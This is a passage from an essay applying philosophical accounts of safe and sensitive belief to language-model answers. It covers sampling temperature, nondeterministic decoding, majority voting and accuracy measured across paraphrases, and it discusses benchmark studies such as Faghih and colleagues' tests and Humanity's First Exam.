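Most of these prompts ask a different question from the plain one, so they are not perturbations of it, and errors on them don't show that the plain answer was unsafe. The errors matter more for what a user may conclude. Someone who thinks Verdi wrote *The Barber of Seville* is the person who most needs correcting, and she could easily ask about "Verdi's" opera. A model that names Rossini when asked directly may still not correct her.

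### When a searched prompt counts

A reasonable rule is that a prompt found by searching counts against a correct answer only if it would have counted had the tester found it without searching. The prompt must meet the usual criteria for a nearby case, and the model's answer to it must actually be wrong. It can be a prompt that someone other than the user would have typed, as long as it could easily have reached the model in the user's situation.

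If the prompt fails only because it could not easily have reached the model, it is like a barn façade in Sweden. It shows a limit on the environments in which the model can be trusted, which matters to a company that plans to use the model elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the user's answer was lucky.

To apply the rule, a tester can simplify a prompt that causes an error until she finds which features are responsible. If a double negative is enough, the error is close for many users, because people write double negatives without meaning to. If the error occurs only when the prompt also has archaic verbs and three nested clauses, it is remote for nearly all users.

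Some people will dislike one consequence of this rule. If an app began rewriting its users' questions in a style that causes the model to make errors, the model could stop knowing things for those users without any change to its weights, even when it still answered correctly. Henry would lose his knowledge in the same way if workmen put up the façades overnight. Most people surveyed thought he would still know that a real barn was a barn, and anyone who agrees has a reason to judge the model by its ability and report the error-causing prompts separately.

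## Random sampling and the chance of a different answer

A model can answer "Paris" and then "Lyon" to exactly the same prompt, because many systems pick each token partly at random. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is.

### How temperature changes the odds

A model gives every possible next token a raw score, and the system then converts the scores into probabilities. If token i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is:

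p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) to the power x, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. A low temperature increases the differences between scores, so the highest-scoring token gets more of the probability, while a high temperature reduces those differences.

Suppose "Paris" scores 5, "Lyon" scores 3 and everything else scores too low to matter. The probability of "Paris" depends only on the difference of 2, and at temperature T it is 1 / (1 + exp(−2/T)).

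| Temperature | "Paris" | "Lyon" | Chance that 20 independent samples all say "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 70% |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 8% |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.2% |

At temperature 1, a tester who asks once will probably see the right answer, but one who asks 20 times has a 92% chance of seeing "Lyon" at least once.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain how a computer chooses a token at random. It generates a number between 0 and 1, and each token covers a part of that range as wide as its probability. If "Paris" covers the range up to 0.88 and "Lyon" covers the rest, then 0.35 gives "Paris" and 0.93 gives "Lyon". A deterministic program generates the numbers from a starting value called a seed, so the same seed gives the same answer if nothing else changes.

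### Whether an unlucky sample is a nearby case

A different random number meets the four criteria for a nearby case better than most paraphrases do. The question, the evidence and the method stay the same, and the user doesn't have to do anything differently.

The seed determined that the model would say "Paris", but the seed could easily have been different, unless the system always uses the same one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Williamson's answer to a similar objection about determinism. A ball balanced on the tip of a cone is not safe from falling, even in a deterministic world, because conditions at the time could easily have been slightly different.

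It is harder to say how likely a wrong answer must be to make a belief unsafe. On a small-risk view, a belief is safe if the chance of error is low enough. Hornischer's probabilistic reading of robustness is similar. Williamson holds a no-risk view, on which a belief is safe only if there is no error in any close case. Besides arguing that small risks add up, he points out that a man who was shot was not safe from being shot. On the small-risk view, the man might have been safe, because the shooting might have been unlikely. Similarly, if a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of saying "Lyon" and says it, it would be odd to tell the user that the model was safe from that mistake.

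### Closeness and chance

The no-risk view would be very demanding if every possible sample counted as close. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio use a dropped marble to illustrate the problem in *Knowledge and Objective Chance*. According to quantum physics, the marble has a tiny chance of passing straight through the house and landing on the ground underneath. If anything with some chance of happening happens in a close world, nobody could know that the marble would land on the floor.

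The same principle would make almost every sampled answer unsafe, at least on the globalised version of safety, because the formula never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Even if "Paris" scored 20 points higher than "Lyon", "Lyon" would still have about a two-in-a-billion chance of being sampled at temperature 1.

Some systems avoid this by discarding unlikely tokens before sampling. A setting called top-p keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.88, a top-p of 0.85 keeps only "Paris", so the system can't produce "Lyon", but a top-p of 0.9 allows "Lyon" as well. A tester could treat this setting as part of the method, but even with top-p at 0.85, the protection may disappear if a slight rewording lowers the probability of "Paris" to 0.84.

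A weaker principle is that anything with a *high* chance of happening happens in some close world. This is hard to deny, since a washing machine with a high chance of breaking down could easily break down. But Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio show that it also causes trouble. Suppose a vast number of people each drop a marble and believe that it will land on the floor. There is a high chance that at least one marble will pass through the floor, so this happens in some close world, and somebody there has a false belief. Since everyone is in the same position, it would be arbitrary to say that only some of them know. If none of them know, whether you know where your marble will land depends on how many other people are dropping theirs.

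A popular model raises the same problem. If a million people ask it for the capital of France, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting "Lyon", somebody will almost certainly get it. But that seems a poor reason to call the answer "Paris" unsafe for any particular user, who would have faced the same risk if nobody else had asked.

Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio describe three ways out, each with a cost:

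- **Allow a few errors in close worlds.** This fits the small-risk view, but it lets in some beliefs that are true by luck. In one of their examples, a woman believes that a match will light when she strikes it. The striking fails, but a freak burst of radiation lights it anyway. Her belief is true in most close worlds, but she doesn't seem to know it.
- **Measure closeness around one person or one belief.** Other people's marbles then no longer matter. However, someone might know each of many claims without being able to know all of them together.
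- **Deny that high chance implies closeness.** This weakens the connection between safety and danger that made safety attractive in the first place.

They call a version of the second "a serious option", and it suits language models well because it judges an answer by the risk this user faced just before the system drew the token. The timing matters because, as 3:16 AM notes in discussing Hawthorne, many accounts of physical chance give past events a chance of one, which would make beliefs about them safe too easily.

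Pritchard's view may be very strict about sampling, although it might seem more lenient because it allows some errors in less close worlds. In his lottery example, a win is unlikely but happens in a close world. He thinks a misprint in the newspaper's lottery results is less close, even if it is more likely, because several checks would have to fail. A wrong sample is more like the lottery win, because only one random number has to be different. So a world where the model answers "Lyon" could be very close even if the chance of that answer is one in a million.

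That seems too strict. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio imagine a woman whose brain runs a lottery before each deduction, with a one-in-a-million chance of causing an error, and they still call her an excellent deducer. If such small risks ruled out knowledge, people might know very little. A 12% chance of "Lyon" is surely too high for knowledge, and two in a billion is surely low enough. For anything in between, a tester should report the estimated chance of error and let readers apply their own standard.

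### Always taking the likeliest token

The temperature formula divides by the temperature, so it doesn't work at zero. Systems that offer temperature 0 usually switch to greedy decoding, which removes the random draw but hides how close the candidates' probabilities were. If "Paris" and "Lyon" are the only real candidates, greedy decoding gives "Paris" every time, whether its probability is 51% or 99.99%.

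Even greedy decoding can give different answers to the same prompt. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. The Lab found that answers vary mainly because servers process several users' requests together, in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it can change the order of the additions. The same batch would give the same results, but a user can't control who else is sending requests.

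Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the effect in a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They compared the model's next-token choices when it processed each text alone with its choices when it processed 32 texts together. Only 62 of 32,640 choices changed, all where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. If those were the only two candidates, their probabilities would be about 51% and 49%, or closer. Running the texts alone a second time changed nothing. In another test, with a related model, batching altered the gap between the top two scores at more than half of the steps for 256-token texts but at none for 512-token texts, so testing only the longer texts would have missed the problem.

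These small differences can matter a lot when a model writes out long reasoning, because one changed token can change the reasoning that follows. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran several models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. When they repeated the test with more precise 32-bit numbers, the variation disappeared. In one case where two runs diverged, the probabilities of "know" and "have" were 49.75% and 43.91% in the first run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in the second.

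A near-tie under greedy decoding is like a ball balanced on the tip of a cone. The answer may be the same on every run today, but a busier server or a trivial rewording could change it. If the tester can see the model's probabilities, she should report the gap between the top two answers as well as the top answer itself.

### Majority voting

Another way to reduce randomness is to sample several answers and take the most common one. If each sample independently has a 0.88 chance of being "Paris" and is otherwise "Lyon", a majority vote of five samples gives "Lyon" 1.4% of the time. With 21 samples, this happens in about one vote in 120,000.

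Voting is a different method from sampling once, so it can be safe when a single sample isn't. If a company's system takes a vote before showing an answer, the tester should assess the vote. But if users see a single sample, a good result from the tester's vote doesn't make that sample safe.

A vote can also end in "I don't know" when the samples disagree. Suppose the system answers only if at least four of the five samples match. It then says "Paris" 89% of the time, "Lyon" less than 0.1% of the time, and "I don't know" the remaining 11%. This improves globalised safety but not adherence, because the system still fails to give the true answer just as often as before.

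Voting helps little with near-ties. If "Paris" has a probability of 52%, a vote over 21 samples chooses it only about 57% of the time. If the most probable answer is wrong, voting makes that answer more likely to be chosen. The most probable answer can also change with the wording, so a vote that is almost unanimous for one prompt may have a different result for a paraphrase. Voting across paraphrases would address that problem, but that is a different method.

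### Separating wording from randomness

Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, propose a way to work out how much of the variation in a model's answers comes from each source. They divide the total variance into three shares:

- **Purpose:** differences between the average answers to different questions.
- **Wording:** differences between the average answers to different wordings of the same question.
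- **Model uncertainty:** differences between repeated answers to the same prompt.

Suppose we ask a model how many hours it takes to travel to Paris from each of two cities. We word each question in two ways and sample two answers for each wording.

| Starting point | Wording | Answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | A | 7, 9 | 8 |
| Boston | B | 9, 11 | 10 |
| London | A | 2, 4 | 3 |
| London | B | 4, 6 | 5 |

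The averages for the two cities are 9 and 4, each 2.5 away from the overall average of 6.5, so the variance due to purpose is 2.5², or 6.25. Each wording's average is 1 away from its city's average, and each answer is 1 away from its wording's average, so the variances due to wording and model uncertainty are both 1. The total is 8.25. Purpose therefore accounts for 76% of the variation, and wording and model uncertainty for 12% each.

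Kunievsky and Evans applied this to five models, using questions about travel, health and other everyday subjects. They made paraphrases by translating each question through two other languages and back. In larger models, purpose accounted for more of the variation, though often only slightly more and not in every subject.

This method is designed to measure consistency, not truth, so a model that always gave the same wrong answer to each question could score perfectly. The shares also depend on which questions the tester includes. If we replaced London with a city much further away than Boston, the purpose share could rise and the wording share fall, even if wording affected the answers as much as before. The model-uncertainty share is also hard to interpret because, as Kunievsky and Evans note, it combines sampling randomness, the model's lack of confidence and the openness of tasks such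 as telling a random joke, where answers should vary.

They also suggest that comparing only the purpose and wording shares approximates what would happen at temperature 0. This approximation can fail when two answers are nearly tied. If "Paris" has a probability of 51% under one wording and 49% under another, wording hardly affects the average, but greedy decoding always picks "Paris" under the first wording and the other answer under the second.

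### Keeping sampling noise out of a paraphrase test

A tester who samples each wording only once could easily blame the paraphrase for a difference caused by random sampling. If the model has a 0.88 chance of answering "Paris" under both wordings, the two answers will still differ about 21% of the time.

Even at temperature 0, repeating a prompt can change the output, so the baseline is not always zero. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that about 24% of gpt-4o-mini's outputs were distinct when the prompt was repeated, compared with 57% when it was perturbed. These figures include harmless differences in the text, but they show why a tester needs to repeat the original prompt as well as reword it.

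Some models don't let users choose the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) describes this restriction in GPT-5 and deals with it by running the same task three times. Individual answers can change even when the average is stable. The overall success rate was close to 96% in each run, but the number of valid results was the same in all three runs for only 33 of the 43 items.

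The following procedure avoids most of these problems.

1. Fix the model version, temperature and other decoding settings, using the ones that users will have.
2. Ask the original question and every paraphrase the same number of times, in mixed order, so that changes in server load don't affect one wording more than another.
3. Mark each answer as right, wrong or no answer, treating "3" and "three" as the same.
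4. Compare the share of right answers under each wording with the share under the original. With 20 samples each and a true rate of 0.88, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to about 20 percentage points. With 200 samples each, that falls to about 6 points.
5. Retest any paraphrase that seems harmful using new samples. Among a hundred harmless paraphrases, a few will look harmful by chance.
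6. Report the error rate for the original wording separately from the changes caused by rewording. An unlucky sample tells the tester nothing about the paraphrase, but it still gives the user a wrong answer.

If the tester runs the model herself, she can use greedy decoding with 32-bit numbers and a fixed batch size instead. That removes most of the noise and takes far fewer runs, but the result applies only to greedy decoding. Users who get sampled answers face a risk of error that this test doesn't measure.

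## Measuring how many correct answers are stable

A tester who asks every question on a test in several wordings gets a grid of answers, with a row for each question and a column for each wording. Two models can look identical on one summary of this grid and very different on another.

### Five kinds of accuracy

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, use five kinds of accuracy, some of them under other names:

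- **Original accuracy:** the share of questions that the model answers correctly in their original wording. Most benchmarks report only this.
- **Average accuracy:** the share of wordings that it answers correctly, calculated for each question and then averaged over all the questions.
- **Majority-vote accuracy:** the share of questions for which its most common answer is correct.
- **Strict accuracy:** the share of questions that it answers correctly under every tested wording.
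- **Any-correct accuracy:** the share of questions that it answers correctly under at least one tested wording.

They also measure how often answers change. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the original answer and the majority answer get different marks. The flip rate is the share of originally correct answers for which the majority answer is wrong. A second flip rate covers cases where the original answer is wrong and the majority answer is right.

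These flip rates depend on the majority, so they miss an answer that fails under only one or two wordings. A tester can include such answers by dividing strict accuracy by original accuracy and subtracting the result from 1, which gives the share of originally correct answers that fail under at least one other wording.

### Two models with the same average

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions in five wordings, including the original. Model A is always right on 80 questions and always wrong on the other 20. Model B has an 80% chance of being right on any wording of any question, independently of its other answers. The table shows their expected scores.

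| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Majority-vote accuracy | 80% | 94% |
| Strict accuracy | 80% | 33% |
| Any-correct accuracy | 80% | 99.97% |
| Mismatch rate | 0% | 19% |
| Correct answers lost in the majority vote | 0% | 3% |
| Correct answers that fail under another wording | 0% | 59% |

Model B's strict accuracy is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and its any-correct accuracy is 1 − 0.2⁵, or about 99.97%. An ordinary benchmark would not distinguish the two models, even though most of B's correct answers are fragile on this test and none of A's are.

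B is still better for some purposes. A company that can ask each question five ways and take a vote would get 94% of answers right with B and 80% with A. Someone who asks once is equally likely to get a right answer from either model, but if A's answer is right, it would also have been right with any of the other four wordings.

The last two rows show that the result depends heavily on how a flip is defined. B loses 3% of its correct answers if most wordings must fail, and 59% if one failure is enough.

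A tester can measure the effect of rewording on model B by comparing its average accuracy with its original accuracy on all 100 questions. A common mistake is to keep only the questions that B answered correctly in the original wording. B's accuracy on those is 100% because the tester selected only correct answers, and it will be about 80% when she rewords the questions. She might wrongly conclude that rewording lowers B's accuracy by 20 percentage points, although the new wordings are no harder than the old ones.

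A tester who uses majority votes must also decide whether to group all wrong answers together or count each one separately. If the correct answer is 7 and a model answers 7, 7, 12, 15 and 20, most of its answers are wrong, but the most common one is right. Voting on the answers themselves would return 7, while marking each answer right or wrong and taking the majority of the marks would count the question as a failure.

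### How extra wordings change the scores

Strict accuracy can only fall as a tester adds wordings, and any-correct accuracy can only rise. If a model has an independent 95% chance of being right under each wording, its strict accuracy is 77% with five wordings, 60% with ten and 36% with twenty. So it's misleading to compare one model's strict accuracy on five wordings with another's on ten. For the same reason, the program that searched for harmful paraphrases succeeded far more often when it had five attempts at a question.

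Average accuracy alone is a poor guide to how many answers are stable, because errors on different wordings may not be independent. If average accuracy over ten wordings is 95%, strict accuracy could be as high as 95%, if all the errors fall on the same 5% of questions, or as low as 50%, if every error falls on a different question.

If questions have different numbers of wordings, a tester can put them on the same footing by asking how the model would have done on a smaller random selection. Suppose it answered c of a question's n wordings correctly. The chance that k wordings chosen at random are all among those c is:

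C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If a model answers nine of a question's ten wordings correctly, the chance that it answered five randomly chosen wordings all correctly is 126/252, or 50%. Averaging this chance over all the questions gives a strict accuracy for five wordings, however many the tester used.

### How many wordings are enough

A model that answers a question correctly under all 30 wordings tested may still have an error rate of almost 10%. If its true error rate were 10%, it would have about a 4% chance of answering all 30 correctly (0.9³⁰). The usual 95% upper confidence limit is the error rate at which that chance is 5%, which here is 9.5%.

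If a model makes no mistakes over many wordings, the limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of wordings. A tester needs about 300 wordings without a mistake to bring the limit down to 1%, and about 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1%. With only five wordings, the exact limit is 45%. This matters most for Williamson's version of safety, which allows no errors in close cases, because no finite number of successes can show that there are none.

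The calculation also assumes that the tester's wordings are a random sample of what her users would type, which is not true of paraphrases written by a language model.

Testing 100 questions in five wordings produces 500 answers, but answers to the same question are not independent of one another. Model A's five answers to each question are always all right or all wrong, so the tester has only 100 independent observations. The standard error of A's 80% score is therefore 4 percentage points, whereas treating all 500 answers as independent would give 1.8. To avoid overstating the score's precision, the tester can repeatedly draw whole questions at random with replacement, keep all the answers to each, and recalculate the score thousands of times to see how much it varies.

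Pooling also doesn't show which answers are safe. If a model made no errors on a thousand questions, each asked in five wordings, that would be good evidence that errors are rare overall, but each question would still have had only five trials.

### Faghih and colleagues' tests of 13 models

Researchers measured these changes well before 2026. Faghih and colleagues cite the 2021 ParaRel study by Elazar and colleagues, which found that older language models often completed a statement of fact differently when it was paraphrased. They also cite Sclar and colleagues, who found in 2023 that trivial changes to a prompt's formatting could change accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Most earlier studies used multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank questions, or reported only overall accuracy.

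Faghih and colleagues instead let models answer freely and compared their answers across different wordings of each question. They drew questions at random from four datasets: SimpleQA (short factual questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), GSM8K (school maths problems) and MATH-500 (competition maths). GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, following instructions such as to reorder the clauses or adopt a casual tone. Each paraphrase then had to pass three checks.

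1. It had to share less than 80% of its words with the original, measured against the shorter of the two.
2. GPT-4.1-mini had to judge that it asked the same thing, with no constraint added or removed.
3. Another model had to find that each version implied the other.

Five people compared about 1,250 pairs of questions and agreed with these checks on 92% of the GSM8K pairs and 98% of the TruthfulQA pairs.

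The 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier, ranged from Qwen-3 0.6B to GPT-4.1. They answered with deterministic decoding, which removes most sampling noise. On the two factual sets, other models marked each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

Average accuracy was usually within 5 points of original accuracy, and the largest difference was 7.3 points. Results on individual questions were much less stable. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the original wordings and 38.4% by majority vote. But the majority vote was wrong on 11% of the questions the model had originally answered correctly, and right on 7% of the others. Each change affected about 4% of all questions, so they nearly cancelled out.

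The table gives some of their results in percentages. The last column is calculated from the strict and original figures.

| Model and question set | Original | Average | Strict | Any-correct | Correct answers that fail under another wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3 | 37.4 | 25.0 | 49.2 | 35 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8 | 17.4 | 7.6 | 31.0 | 62 |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 73.7 | 58.5 | 85.7 | 23 |
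| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 56.6 | 55.8 | 40.2 | 72.2 | 29 |
| Llama-3 8B, TruthfulQA | 28.8 | 29.6 | 13.1 | 51.0 | 55 |
| Qwen-3 32B, TruthfulQA | 65.2 | 61.3 | 44.1 | 75.5 | 32 |
| Qwen-3 32B with reasoning, TruthfulQA | 81.8 | 80.3 | 69.8 | 87.6 | 15 |

These models are between A and B, and the stronger ones are closer to A. If GPT-4.1's errors on TruthfulQA had been independent, its strict accuracy would have been about 22% with just five wordings. It was actually 58.5%, so the model answered most of those questions either always correctly or never correctly. Still, nearly a quarter of the answers an ordinary benchmark would have marked correct failed under some other wording.

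The highest mismatch rates, about 23%, were for Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA and Qwen-3 0.6B on MATH-500. About half of the TruthfulQA mismatches were between a wrong answer and no attempt, so they didn't involve a right answer becoming wrong. On MATH-500, every mismatch was between a right answer and a wrong one.

Larger models were generally more consistent. Letting the Qwen-3 models reason at length before answering also helped on average, but not on every task. On SimpleQA, reasoning raised Qwen-3 32B's mismatch rate from 15% to 20.5%, perhaps because reasoning can't supply a fact that the model doesn't reliably recall. The TruthfulQA results in the table are harder to compare, because they cover 388 questions without reasoning and only 275 with it.

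### Faulty paraphrases and conflicting figures

A single faulty paraphrase can make a question fail the strict test. On GSM8K, human checkers disagreed with the automatic checks on about 8% of pairs. Each question had about eight paraphrases. If every disagreement reflected a faulty paraphrase, and these were spread at random, about half the questions would have had at least one.

Two results suggest that faulty paraphrases were a real problem for the maths questions. First, all 13 models, whose original accuracy ranged from 63% to 95%, lost between 3 and 6.5 points of average accuracy on GSM8K. We would expect weak and strong models to lose similar amounts if a few per cent of the paraphrases had become impossible to answer correctly. Second, when Faghih and colleagues also required GPT-5 to approve the paraphrases, GPT-4.1's mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% and GPT-4.1-mini's from 2.7%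 to 1.4%, while the rates for weaker models hardly changed. Faghih and colleagues conclude that their findings hold under the stricter check. The general pattern does, but faulty paraphrases may account for much of the instability they found in the strongest models on this task.

They also give two different strict accuracies for the maths sets. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, one table has 70.0% and another has 87.2%. The lower figure fits their other results better. If the model answered 87.2% of questions correctly under every wording, at most 12.8% could have mixed results, and two randomly chosen wordings of a question would differ in correctness at most 6.4% of the time. They report a rate of about 8%. The strict figures for SimpleQA and TruthfulQA are the same in both places, so the table above uses only those sets.

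The answers may also have changed because the models had seen the benchmark questions during training and memorised the answers to those exact wordings. Faghih and colleagues reply that models often failed on the original and succeeded on a paraphrase, which memorisation can't explain. Memorisation therefore isn't the whole explanation, though it may still have contributed to the losses.

### Being right at least once

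GPT-4.1 answered at least one paraphrase correctly for 45% of the TruthfulQA questions it had originally failed. Faghih and colleagues take results like this as evidence of latent knowledge, which the model has but doesn't reliably retrieve. They argue that a correct answer is unlikely to come from chance, because someone who knew only that the capital of France was a city would still have thousands of cities to choose from.

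But a model rarely guesses among thousands of options. For example, it may have narrowed the date of a minor treaty to one decade. If it picks a year from that decade at random for each of nine wordings of the question, it has a 61% chance of being right at least once. For a yes-or-no question, random guessing gives a 97% chance with only five wordings. Any-correct accuracy would count most such questions as known.

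A tester can check for this by choosing a plausible wrong answer to each question in advance and counting the questions on which the model gives that answer at least once. If the wrong date "1923" appears as often as the true date "1926", the appearance of "1926" is no evidence that the model knows it. If the true answer appears much more often, the model probably has some information about it, though this may fall well short of knowledge.

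Faghih and colleagues also tried to bring out latent knowledge by asking models to paraphrase each question themselves before giving a single answer. On part of SimpleQA, this raised the share of correct answers for six of seven models. The cost for some of them was a large increase in wrong answers:

| Model | Correct: before → after | Incorrect: before → after | Not attempted: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
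| GPT-3.5-turbo | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% |

GPT-3.5-turbo gave about nine more wrong answers for every extra correct one. It mostly just answered more often, so a user who trusted its answers would have been misled more often. GPT-4o was the only model to lose accuracy, and it also gave fewer wrong answers.

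### Humanity's First Exam

Much newer models also score lower when they have to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average score fell to 85.8% when they had to answer groups of related questions correctly on every attempt.

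The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants. To pass a family, a model must answer all four questions correctly on four attempts each, so one mistake in 16 answers fails the family (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, scoring 97.8% on a single try and passing 92.4% of families. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%, and the weakest model passed 18.6%.

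If Astra's errors had been independent, it would have passed only about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). Its errors were therefore concentrated in a few families, and it was completely reliable on most of the rest. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern on TruthfulQA, but with much lower accuracy.

However, the exam doesn't isolate the effect of wording. The variants can change the objects or layout of a picture as well as the words, so many of them are different questions with different answers. Repeated attempts also add sampling noise, so a model could fail a family because it got one variant wrong every time or because it gave one wrong answer by chance.

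Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 of the questions include images and that errors of visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers. Misjudging positions, directions or paths accounted for 31%, and miscounting objects for 23%. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text. Miscounting mugs in a picture is a different problem from failing to retrieve a capital city that the model knows.

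The scores also don't estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also wanted failures that would look absurd. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it leaves out the many easy questions that those models always answered correctly. According to Faisal, human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt at the exam. That is below the best models' single-try scores and can't be compared with the scores for whole families.

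Most of the questions are private, so developers can't easily train their models on them. Rojas notes that the exam's confidence intervals come from resampling whole families 10,000 times, so 16 answers to one family don't count as 16 independent results.

### Which score fits which version of safety

For stable facts such as the capital of France, these scores are evidence about globalised safety and adherence, not plain safety. Assuming the tester has chosen suitable nearby cases and the original answer is correct, the closest matches are as follows.

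| Condition | What the tester should find for each question |
|---|---|
| Globalised safety with no errors allowed, as for Sosa and Williamson | No wrong answer under any wording |
| Globalised safety in Pritchard's version | No wrong answer under the closest wordings, and few under the others |
| A small risk of error | A low share of wrong answers, weighted by how likely the user was to type each wording |
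| Globalised safety that covers similar questions | No wrong answer to any question in the family |
| Adherence | A correct answer under every wording |

Strict accuracy comes closest to the first row, but it is too demanding because it also counts "I don't know" as a failure. It therefore tests globalised safety and adherence together. A cautious model could score much lower on strict accuracy than on safety alone. When Faghih and colleagues reworded the SimpleQA questions, GPT-4o's correct answers fell from 19.8% to 17.4%, but its wrong answers also fell, from 24.4% to 19.1%. The share of questions it didn't attempt rose by about 8 points. Some of the answers that failed the strict test probably became "I don't know" and never became false. To test safety separately, a tester should report the share of originally correct answers that never become wrong, alongside strict accuracy.

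For Pritchard's version, she needs to divide the wordings into two groups before seeing the answers. She might require perfect accuracy on the plainest wordings and allow one error in twenty on the rest. For the small-risk view, she needs an estimate of how often people use each wording.

The family scores in Humanity's First Exam are closest to the fourth row. If a model counts the mugs correctly in one picture but miscounts them in a similar one, the mistake could count against its correct answer on Williamson's version but not Ball's.

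Average accuracy doesn't match any of these conditions, because it doesn't show whether the errors fall on a few questions or are spread across all of them. It is still the right score for estimating how often a typical question will get a correct answer. Majority-vote accuracy is relevant only to systems that take a vote. Any-correct accuracy doesn't match any of the conditions either, because a model can score 100% on it and still give a false answer to at least one wording of every question.

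## Testing sensitivity with altered training data and edited facts

Suppose a model correctly gives Italy as a footballer's birthplace under every wording a tester tries. The answer may still be a guess based on his Italian-sounding surname, in which case it would have been the same if he had been born in Argentina. Rewording the question can't reveal this, so the tester has to vary the fact itself or find a substitute for doing so.

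### From the fact to the answer

A language model learns facts from what people write. Germany's capital is Berlin, so journalists, teachers and mapmakers write that it is, and a model trained on their texts learns to answer "Berlin". Reynolds describes this as inheritance, because people's corrections of their own mistakes can shape the model's answers if those corrections survive in the training texts. After training, a change in the world can't affect the model's answer unless the model can search the web or consult another live source.

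If Germany had kept Bonn, the capital of West Germany, as its capital after reunification in 1990, people would have written "Bonn" in decades of newspapers, atlases and school quizzes. A model trained on those texts would almost certainly have answered "Bonn", so the answer "Berlin" looks sensitive to the fact.

In the footballer's case, by contrast, the model would have made the same guess if he had been born in Argentina, because it was relying on his surname. A few articles about him would have been different, but the model wasn't using them. Reynolds draws a similar contrast using the claim that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead. A laboratory gets that figure by measuring the sample, while a model might produce it because similar figures are common in such reports.

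However, the model would still answer "Berlin" if Germany had moved its capital to Bonn this morning. One could argue that this possible world is closer to ours than one that diverged in 1990, because it shares nearly all of our history. If so, hardly anything a model learned in training is sensitive.

Researchers have four ways of testing sensitivity or something like it, and each varies a different part of the chain.

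| Test | What varies | What the tester has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that changed between training dates | The fact and the texts, along with everything else that changed | The models are otherwise alike |
| Matched cases in which a stereotype misleads | The person or thing in the question | The matched cases show what would have happened in the original case |
| Training on altered documents | The texts | The texts would have followed the fact |
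| Knowledge editing | The weights | Different texts would have changed the weights in a similar way |

### Facts that changed between training dates

Models trained before and after a fact changes learn from texts about different states of the world. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes a series of models, each trained only on text available up to a certain year. The researchers asked each model who would be president after various US elections, and the models named most of the presidents elected before their cutoffs.

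The purpose was to check that no later information had leaked into the training data, but the same design can test sensitivity. If a model trained on text up to 2007 can't name the winner of the 2008 election and one trained on text up to 2010 can, the second model presumably learned the answer from reports of the result. If both models were guessing, they would have done about equally well.

Leaks of later information into the training data would spoil this comparison. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) warns that scanned documents with the wrong date can cause them. Leaks don't seem to be a large problem in practice, since *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that models trained on historical text generally keep to their cutoff dates. However, its test, which measures a model's surprisal at later events, can't rule out every leak.

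In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) collected 3,511 questions about who leads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns a company, along with the exact dates on which each post changed hands. They put the questions to six models whose training data ended between September 2022 and June 2024. When a post had changed hands after a model's training data ended, they separated answers that named a former holder, which they call stale recall, from answers that named someone who had never held the post.

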